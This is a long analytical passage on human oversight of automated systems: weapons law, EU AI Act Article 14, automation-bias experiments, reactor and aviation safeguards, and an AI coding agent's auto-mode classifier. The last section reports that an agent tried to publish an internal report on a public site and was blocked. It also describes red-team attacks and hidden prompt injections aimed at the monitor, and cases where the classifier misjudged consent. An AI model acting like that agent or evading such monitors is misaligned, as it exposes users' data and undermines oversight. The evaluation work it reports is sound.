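Merel Ekelhof, a lawyer who studied how armed forces choose their targets, thinks that many people in the debate look for control in the wrong place. Her *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes how military organisations spread control across a long process. For example, a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud cannot see the target and relies on coordinates that other people have checked. Analysts have identified the building, planners have chosen the bomb and estimated the damage, lawyers have advised, and a commander has approved the strike. If meaningful control depended on what the pilot can see at the moment of release, this attack would lack it, although the attack might be far more carefully considered than a shot by a soldier who can see the enemy.

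Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, goes further in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). People under pressure misidentify targets, so a last-second human approval may add errors instead of removing them. She would put more weight on certification, in which people test a weapon rigorously and allow its use only if it performs the task well enough.

The example of air defence supports both points. Singapore's delegate told the UN session that when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully while the system is operating. In such cases, any human control has to be exercised before the system starts operating.

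Defenders of meaningful human control can accept much of this. Article 36's early proposals already covered the people who plan an attack as well as the operator. The ICRC told the session that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Planners can do this by limiting what the weapon may strike, where and for how long.

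The harder problem is that plans go out of date. ICRC (2026) gives the example of an object that military personnel had used but that returned to purely civilian use before the strike. Planners who had approved it as a target would have been right at the time. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and exclude those that are military only because of their current use. A tank is likely to remain a military target throughout a weapon's flight, so an earlier judgment about it is safer to rely on.

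Certification has a similar weakness. A test shows how a weapon performs under test conditions, and an enemy has good reason to create different ones. Someone still has to judge whether current conditions are close enough to those of the test. Ekelhof and Cummings argue persuasively that this person need not be the one who fires the weapon, but their arguments are a much weaker reason to have no such person at all. Neither planning nor certification helps if the people responsible cannot recall the weapon, or stop using it, when they learn that something has changed.

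### The Geneva outcome of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after a week of negotiations in Geneva, the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told their expert group to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it would be binding. According to the legal news service Jurist, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the convention works by consensus. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

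The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. Campaigners called it the lowest common denominator, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

In early September, the expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument, which contain the latest agreed language on human control. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them a week later in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with international law in armed conflict, and describe how people are to exercise both. They also require that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances.

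Earlier drafts had said "human judgement and control", but in the new phrase "human" describes only the judgment. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest continuous human control while a weapon operates, whereas people might exercise judgment through design, mission planning or the decision to activate it. Britain also supported the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that a lawful attack may need. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human.

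In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the text's affirmation of human control but blamed Russia, the United States and others for weakening the rest. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the last four deletions weaken the tracing condition in particular, because a commander who cannot predict a weapon is poorly placed to accept responsibility for it. The text still requires that people can understand the weapon's effects, which makes up for some of the loss.

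Governments already interpret the agreed wording differently. Before the group adopted it, Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. Austria, which wants a binding protocol, warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

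## Oversight as a legal duty, and the argument that the duty misfires

While diplomats were still negotiating over weapons, the European Union made human oversight a legal requirement for civilian systems, including those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Its first requirements were in data protection law.

### From Article 22 to the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The law allows several exceptions, but even then people can usually ask for a human to review the decision.

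The word "solely" leaves a gap. If a bank's software refuses loans and a clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal, a person has taken part in each decision. European data-protection authorities tried to close the gap in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The British regulator added that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because someone has rubber-stamped it.

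Many countries outside the EU copied the restriction, including Kenya and South Africa. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggested that reviewers should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice.

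Those seven include the 2019 ethics guidelines in which the European Commission's expert group on AI made human oversight the first requirement and asked for a "meaningful opportunity for human choice". The guidelines were voluntary and named no uses of AI that governments should ban outright. Green criticises the group for relying on oversight instead.

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, made human oversight a duty for companies. Article 22 of the GDPR protects a person who is subject to a decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the design of "high-risk" systems, whether or not anyone complains. According to the Commission's *AI Act*, these systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

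### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the Act's other safeguards. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The overseer is therefore a protection layer, much like the operator in a chemical plant, but the Act sets no figure for how often this layer may fail.

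Article 14 then lists what overseers must be able to do. It cites no research, so most of the links in the right-hand column are based on resemblance.

| What the system must allow | Closest earlier idea |
|---|---|
| Overseers understand its capacities and limits, and can monitor it for anomalies | Supervisory control, and research on situation awareness |
| They remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Research on automation bias |
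| They interpret its output correctly | Display design, and the "understanding" part of situation awareness |
| They can decide not to use it, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Data-protection guidance against rubber-stamping |
| They can intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Emergency shutdown in safety engineering |
| For remote biometric identification, two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Independent layers of protection |

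Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those settings could lead to an arrest.

Article 14's clearest borrowing from human-factors research is the term "automation bias", the tendency, despite contrary evidence, to follow an automated recommendation or overlook a problem the system has not flagged. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why it does so. The fullest explanation was in a European Parliament opinion, which warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment and lose chances to practise their skills. Bainbridge had made the point about skills in 1983.

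The Act names no other bias. It leaves out algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it is good. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a company anxious to comply might therefore encourage overseers to overrule its system too often. A job applicant whom the software had rightly recommended could then lose an interview. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep humans in charge of decisions.

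### The provider, the deployer and the dates

The Act divides the work between the "provider", which develops the system, and the "deployer", which uses it. Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applications. The provider must build in oversight tools, such as a clear display and an override button, or specify measures for the retailer to adopt. Under Article 26, the retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training, and authority", and support them.

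Laux and Ruschemeier list workload, tiredness, training and accountability among the likely causes of automation bias. The deployer has much more influence over these than the provider does, yet Article 14 places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider. If the retailer gives one recruiter four hours to check 400 rankings, or 36 seconds each, the provider can put a warning on the screen but cannot hire a second recruiter. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read a similar duty into the deployer's obligation to provide training and support. They also fear that providers will do no more than mention the bias in the instructions.

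The duty would also be hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely proves a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at time stamps to see whether an overseer paid attention.

Often there is also no agreed right answer. In an example they take from other researchers, a provider promises that its hiring software will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men, below the promised 80%. But picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter might reasonably see nothing unfair in the list, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. If the recruiter approves the list, it is hard to tell whether automation bias contributed.

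None of the high-risk rules apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, they now apply as follows:

- **2 December 2027:** systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** AI within products that EU safety law already regulates, listed in Annex I.

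The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. The law presumes that a company following these standards complies with the Act. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment merely bought time.

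### The lawmakers' best case

The case for these laws can hold even if the overseer is no better a judge than the machine in most cases. Suppose software stops a woman's housing benefit because tax records show a large payment in March. A caseworker sees that the payment was back pay for work the woman did the year before. Programmers could write a rule for back pay, but they cannot list every circumstance that might matter, and the caseworker catches some of the errors that remain. Green, a critic of such policies, cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores.

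The argument from dignity would hold even if the caseworker found no mistakes. Officials often have to apply vague or conflicting goals to someone's situation, and fixed rules cannot adapt to unexpected cases. People also tend to find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them. On this view, the woman is owed consideration by someone who can understand what losing the benefit would mean for her.

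She also needs someone to appeal to. The Commission notes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system treated someone unfairly. A reviewer can at least hear her side and look at a payslip that the software never had. An appeal also avoids much of the monitoring problem, because she points out the decision herself and the reviewer doesn't have to watch a long run of correct decisions for a rare mistake.

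Appeals are limited because people must make them. Suppose 1,000 people wrongly lose a benefit, 10% of them appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases. That corrects 80 cases and leaves 920 wrong. Green adds that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and that a remedy may come long after the harm.

### Green's objection

Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. He argues that policies relying on it are flawed because people cannot provide the oversight required of them, and because the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable.

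Green finds a different weakness in each kind of policy. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, since a judge or social worker usually makes the final decision. Policies that stress discretion assume that people know when to overrule an algorithm. But American judges given risk scores have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green argues that requiring "meaningful" review does not help much, because people tend to defer to automated advice even after training, and explanations can increase their trust in bad advice.

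His main example of the second flaw is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of concerns about the tool's accuracy and bias but allowed judges to consult the scores at sentencing, provided that they used their discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to use it if it is not allowed to change any. He thinks the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough to use at all.

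Green also argues that such policies shift responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. Agencies can then praise an algorithm for its precision and, when someone objects, describe it as a mere "second opinion", as Austria's employment service did.

The evidence on judges is less clear than Green suggests. A judge who detains a defendant with a low score may be acting on something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, so a disagreement with the algorithm isn't always a mistake. But such reasons would not easily explain why judges are harsher to Black defendants than to others with the same scores.

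Under his definition, the objection applies to the recruiter with 36 seconds for each ranking, but much less to a safety officer who studies a year of results.

### An experiment on hiring and lending

In 2023, scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a study in Italy and Germany to test whether overseers would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the study in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

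They first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". As a stand-in for a job, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would perform or repay. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out the last two.

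Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. No AI was given to 460 of them, while 474 saw recommendations from the fair model and 477 saw recommendations from the generic one, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

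| Recommendations | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Participants favoured women | Participants favoured Germans |
| Fair model | The bias disappeared | The bias remained |
| Generic model | Participants favoured men | Participants favoured Germans |

Participants did not follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a bias that Article 14 doesn't mention.

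Yet the generic model still turned a preference for women into a preference for men. Recommendations that have little effect on each choice can still have a large effect on the overall pattern. Suppose they change one choice in 20. A participant who makes 12 choices may not notice anything, but among the 477 participants with the generic model, about 286 of 5,724 choices would change. Systemic oversight should look for these aggregate effects.

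The EU Policy Lab (2025), which belongs to the same research centre, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who simply have the power to say no. It is a weaker test of trained overseers, because preventing discrimination wasn't the participants' job and they were paid for picking high performers. The generic models were also more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85% for the fair ones, so ignoring them on grounds of fairness could cost money. (The researchers had no separate test data, which may have flattered all the models.)

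But real workplaces may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

An American experiment found that people followed biased advice more readily. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI models that preferred certain races. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the participants' choices mirrored the models' preferences. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious prejudice. This suggests that raising awareness can help a little, although the test concerns people's own prejudices rather than the reliance on machines that Article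 14 addresses.

### Would Green's alternative work better?

Green would require institutions to justify a system, and any human oversight of it, before they use it. A government agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. For other uses, whether the algorithm is appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

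| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to show that the combination works. It would run experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the system, and keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green models this approval step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

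This avoids assuming that oversight works, because an agency with no evidence could not proceed. But good evidence may be hard to get. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, a trial needs about 50,000 decisions to show overseers 50 mistakes. The agency could instead plant a mistake in one of every 20 cases and finish after 1,000 cases. But overseers who keep finding mistakes will probably stay more alert than they would in the real job. Such a trial can therefore show that oversight fails even in easy conditions, but passing it is weaker evidence that oversight will work in practice.

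The plan also relies on human reviewers. Councillors would be judging a report by an agency that wants its system approved, and they could approve it without much scrutiny. Their task is still easier than the recruiter's, because they have weeks instead of seconds, can call on outside experts, and are not made complacent by a long run of correct results. Green acknowledges that involving the public properly remains an open challenge.

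Approval could reintroduce the second flaw Green identifies, since an algorithm endorsed by a council looks more legitimate than one overseen by a clerk. Green warns that effective human oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose, and the same might be true of effective institutional review. The bans he proposes partly address this problem. A published report also gives critics specific claims to check and shows who made the decision.

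A council cannot learn about one woman's back pay from an approval process, however good, so she would still need a caseworker or an appeal. Green's alternative is therefore better as a condition for using human oversight than as a replacement for it, and he does not propose simply removing people from decisions.

The AI Act may already require part of Green's first stage. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14's requirement is meaningless unless someone checks whether the measures against automation bias work, because the article demands "effective" oversight. If courts agree, companies will need the kind of evidence Green wants, although nothing in Article 14 gives the public a vote.

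### The Data Protection Supervisor's conditions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of Green's criticism but gives more attention to improving the overseer's position. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study:

- The system gives overseers a way to intervene and override it.
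- They have the information they need to understand and evaluate its decisions.
- They have agency, meaning that they are really able to overrule it when appropriate.
- They have "fitting intentions", which means that they try to reduce risks and treat people fairly.

A person can have the formal authority to override an automated system and still lack the agency to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

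The condition about intentions goes beyond anything in Article 14. Under Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared tax and welfare records and sent people demands for repayment. Staff were supposed to review the demands, but performance targets rewarded them for the number issued, and many demands went out without a proper check. An override button would have made little difference, because the targets discouraged staff from using it.

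Many of the remedies are therefore up to the employer. The EDPS recommends enough time for each review, decent working conditions, and no penalty for overruling the system. Training should include examples of the system failing. Where time allows, overseers could record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Two people could check important decisions independently. Employers could also test overseers' attention by inserting fake cases, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

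Outside auditors should then check whether overseers ever disagree with the system. In Spain, an audit of a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence found that police followed it 95% of the time. Police could agree that often because the tool's advice is good or because they trust it blindly, so auditors also need to know how often the police were right to agree.

The EDPS suggests reviewing a sample of decisions when there are too many to check individually, but warns that this finds mistakes only after they have taken effect. Like Green, it wants public evaluation and approval before deployment, and would prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights instead of asking an overseer to correct them. It also calls for standard measures of how well overseers perform, which Article 14 does not provide.

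## The case for replacing human approval with automatic checks

An organisation that measures how well its overseers perform may find that a machine does the same checking better. Some engineers argue that machines should do the checking wherever they do it better than people, and that people should decide beforehand what the machines must stop.

### Automatic shutdown in reactors

Nuclear engineers have long relied on automatic protection. The design rules of the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, require every nuclear power plant to have a protection system that detects unsafe conditions and starts the safety equipment automatically. This system must be able to override the plant's ordinary controls, and it must leave the plant in a safe state if it fails. The design must also prevent operators from undermining the protection, as operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back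 the emergency cooling, while still allowing them to take correct actions in an accident.

People control automatic checks by choosing the limits. Suppose engineers have shown that a reactor is safe up to a pressure of 175 bar. The pressure may keep rising briefly after a shutdown begins, so they calculate that the shutdown must start by 170 bar. The sensor may also be slightly wrong, so they set the trigger at 166 bar. When the reading reaches 166, the control rods go in and stop the chain reaction without anyone's approval.

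Several different readings can trigger the same shutdown. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, a broken pipe in a boiling-water reactor can lower the water level in the reactor vessel and raise the pressure in the containment around it. Either change is enough to shut the reactor down, so it can still shut down if a water gauge is faulty.

Operators still have work to do later in an accident. IAEA guidance lets designers rely on manual action alone for steps that can wait a considerable time, but the designers must show that operators will have clear information, written procedures, training and adequate controls. Safety engineers are reluctant to rely on anything operators must do within minutes.

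### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS to prevent them. AFRL says the system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and starts a recovery at the last instant. The pilot gets control back at a safe altitude and can override the system.

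Edwards Air Force Base reported that one trainee pilot lost consciousness under high g-forces and survived because the system pulled the aircraft up. Neither an alarm nor a request for approval could have helped an unconscious pilot.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. AFRL credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. That count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any unnecessary recoveries. But the system should seldom interfere with a pilot who is deliberately flying low, because it waits until the last instant to take over.

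Reactors and fighter jets suit automatic protection because engineers can define the danger with measurements, and the right response is nearly always the same. An unnecessary shutdown or climb also usually does far less harm than a missed one.

### Überlingen: two instructions and no agreed rule

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, reconstructed what happened in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

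A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and working at two screens alone because a colleague had gone to rest. Managers had tolerated this practice for years. Maintenance technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and the on-screen warning of conflicts. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried to phone Zurich eleven times, but could not get through.

Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft without help from the ground. If two aircraft come dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

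The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated the order to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

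The controller's instruction was late, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The collision would very probably also have been prevented if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The danger came from having two sources of instructions and no clear rule for choosing between them. International rules left the pilots to use their "best judgement". The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions.

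Regulators already knew of a similar case. Albright, in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller contradicted the TCAS instruction to one of two airliners carrying 677 people between them. The pilots saw each other's aircraft and avoided a crash. Under US rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller.

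Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended requiring pilots everywhere to follow TCAS, whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It argued that a pilot has no better basis for deciding how to avoid a collision. The two aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots in the dark, so neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height by eye until the last few seconds. The controller did not know what TCAS had told either crew.

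### The 737 MAX: an override that came too late

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are evidence against trusting automation too readily. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor read far too high, and MCAS repeatedly moved the tail surface to push the nose down.

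Pilots could counter each movement with a switch on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were weaker, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

The crews could overrule the software with two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft and, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used the switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

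Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. In effect, it counted them as a protection layer without testing whether they could do so amid the other warnings a false sensor reading sets off. MCAS would also have failed the standards for reactor protection, because one faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree widely. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

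After Überlingen, the BFU wanted pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller told them otherwise, whereas Boeing's redesign let pilots override MCAS. Both changes make sense, because TCAS had information about the other aircraft that the controller and the crews lacked, while MCAS acted on a single false reading that the pilots' other instruments contradicted. Designers should therefore decide before an emergency whether the person or the system has final authority, and give it to whichever has better information and enough time to use it.

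Designers who give TCAS priority over controllers can still be wrong. An airliner carries only one TCAS unit, and if that unit received a false altitude, a controller with a working radar might have more accurate information. They are assuming that such cases will be rarer than conflicts like the one at Überlingen.

### A coding agent that checks itself

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic applied similar reasoning to its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent had shown users a permission prompt before it ran commands or changed files. From 14 August, an automatic check called auto mode replaced most of these prompts for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

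Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the check works. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without approval, because these actions are harmless or easy to review and undo. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them based on the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might mislead the classifier. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

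The classifier first checks each action quickly, blocking it if in doubt, and then examines the blocked actions more carefully. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage let through more of the dangerous actions.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

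People set the limits in advance. Anthropic wrote more than 20 default rules against actions such as deleting shared data or switching off security logs. Users can add rules, make exceptions and list the servers they trust. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, the agent may also try to delete copies on a shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

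### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the check with human approval, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

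Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped 13.6% of the planted commands and the automatic check blocked 89%. Readers can calculate from the published counts how far their decisions overlapped.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Automatic check allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
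| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human approval added very little protection on top of the check. If either the tester or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have caught 943, only six more than the check alone. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, rather than six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that commands the check missed were also harder for people to spot.

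Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, the fall in a watcher's detection of rare signals over time. But if the researchers did not randomize when the dangerous commands appeared, part of the decline could be because people who approve everything quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

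### How far the evidence goes

The test environment probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work, since they had no project of their own to lose and may not have known which files mattered. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The study does not show which effect was larger, so 13.6% may not be the rate for developers working on their own code.

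Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether catching one makes people more alert to the next, or whether practice would help. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", which may make them easier for a classifier to catch than ordinary commands that go slightly beyond what the user wanted.

In Anthropic's earlier test on such cases, the classifier did worse, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression".

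Few users seem to review that carefully. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line Claude Code users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For these users, the automatic check replaces very little human oversight.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Among these flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

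Suppose, for example, that there are 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. Applying the two percentages gives 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones, so auto mode would look slightly worse. If the system instead flagged automatic sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest.

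Users also chose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when the agent works on live systems. Manual sessions could therefore contain more harm even if manual approval worked just as well as automatic checks.

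Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because users on team and business plans who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. But it commissioned outside tests, in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so Anthropic is less likely to have merely patched known weaknesses.

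Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could make the agent do something harmful. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three new Claude models in auto mode. But even without the check, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against the same models. The models themselves therefore provided nearly all the protection in this test.

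### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, so they can evidently say no to an AI agent.

Bad plans may be more common than bad commands. Reviewing a plan also differs from approving a command. A plan describes the agent's proposed actions, and the user knows what they want better than any classifier does. An approval prompt shows a single command, and the user has to work out its effects in the middle of other work, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

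Careful review of commands can also take much more time per rejection than careful review of plans. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would work for nearly three hours to find one dangerous command. If the same person spent five minutes on each plan and rejected 39% of them, they would reject one about every 13 minutes. A dangerous command might do enough damage to justify the three hours, but few people would stay that careful for that long, and a machine can check every command with little computation.

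Human review therefore seems most worthwhile when decisions are few, errors are fairly common and the person has information the machine lacks. The 39% figure is only indirect evidence for this, because users may have rejected plans over taste and Anthropic did not report whether the plans they approved were good.

A good plan also doesn't guarantee safe actions. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone reviewing the plan could hardly have foreseen this, but an automatic check blocked the upload.

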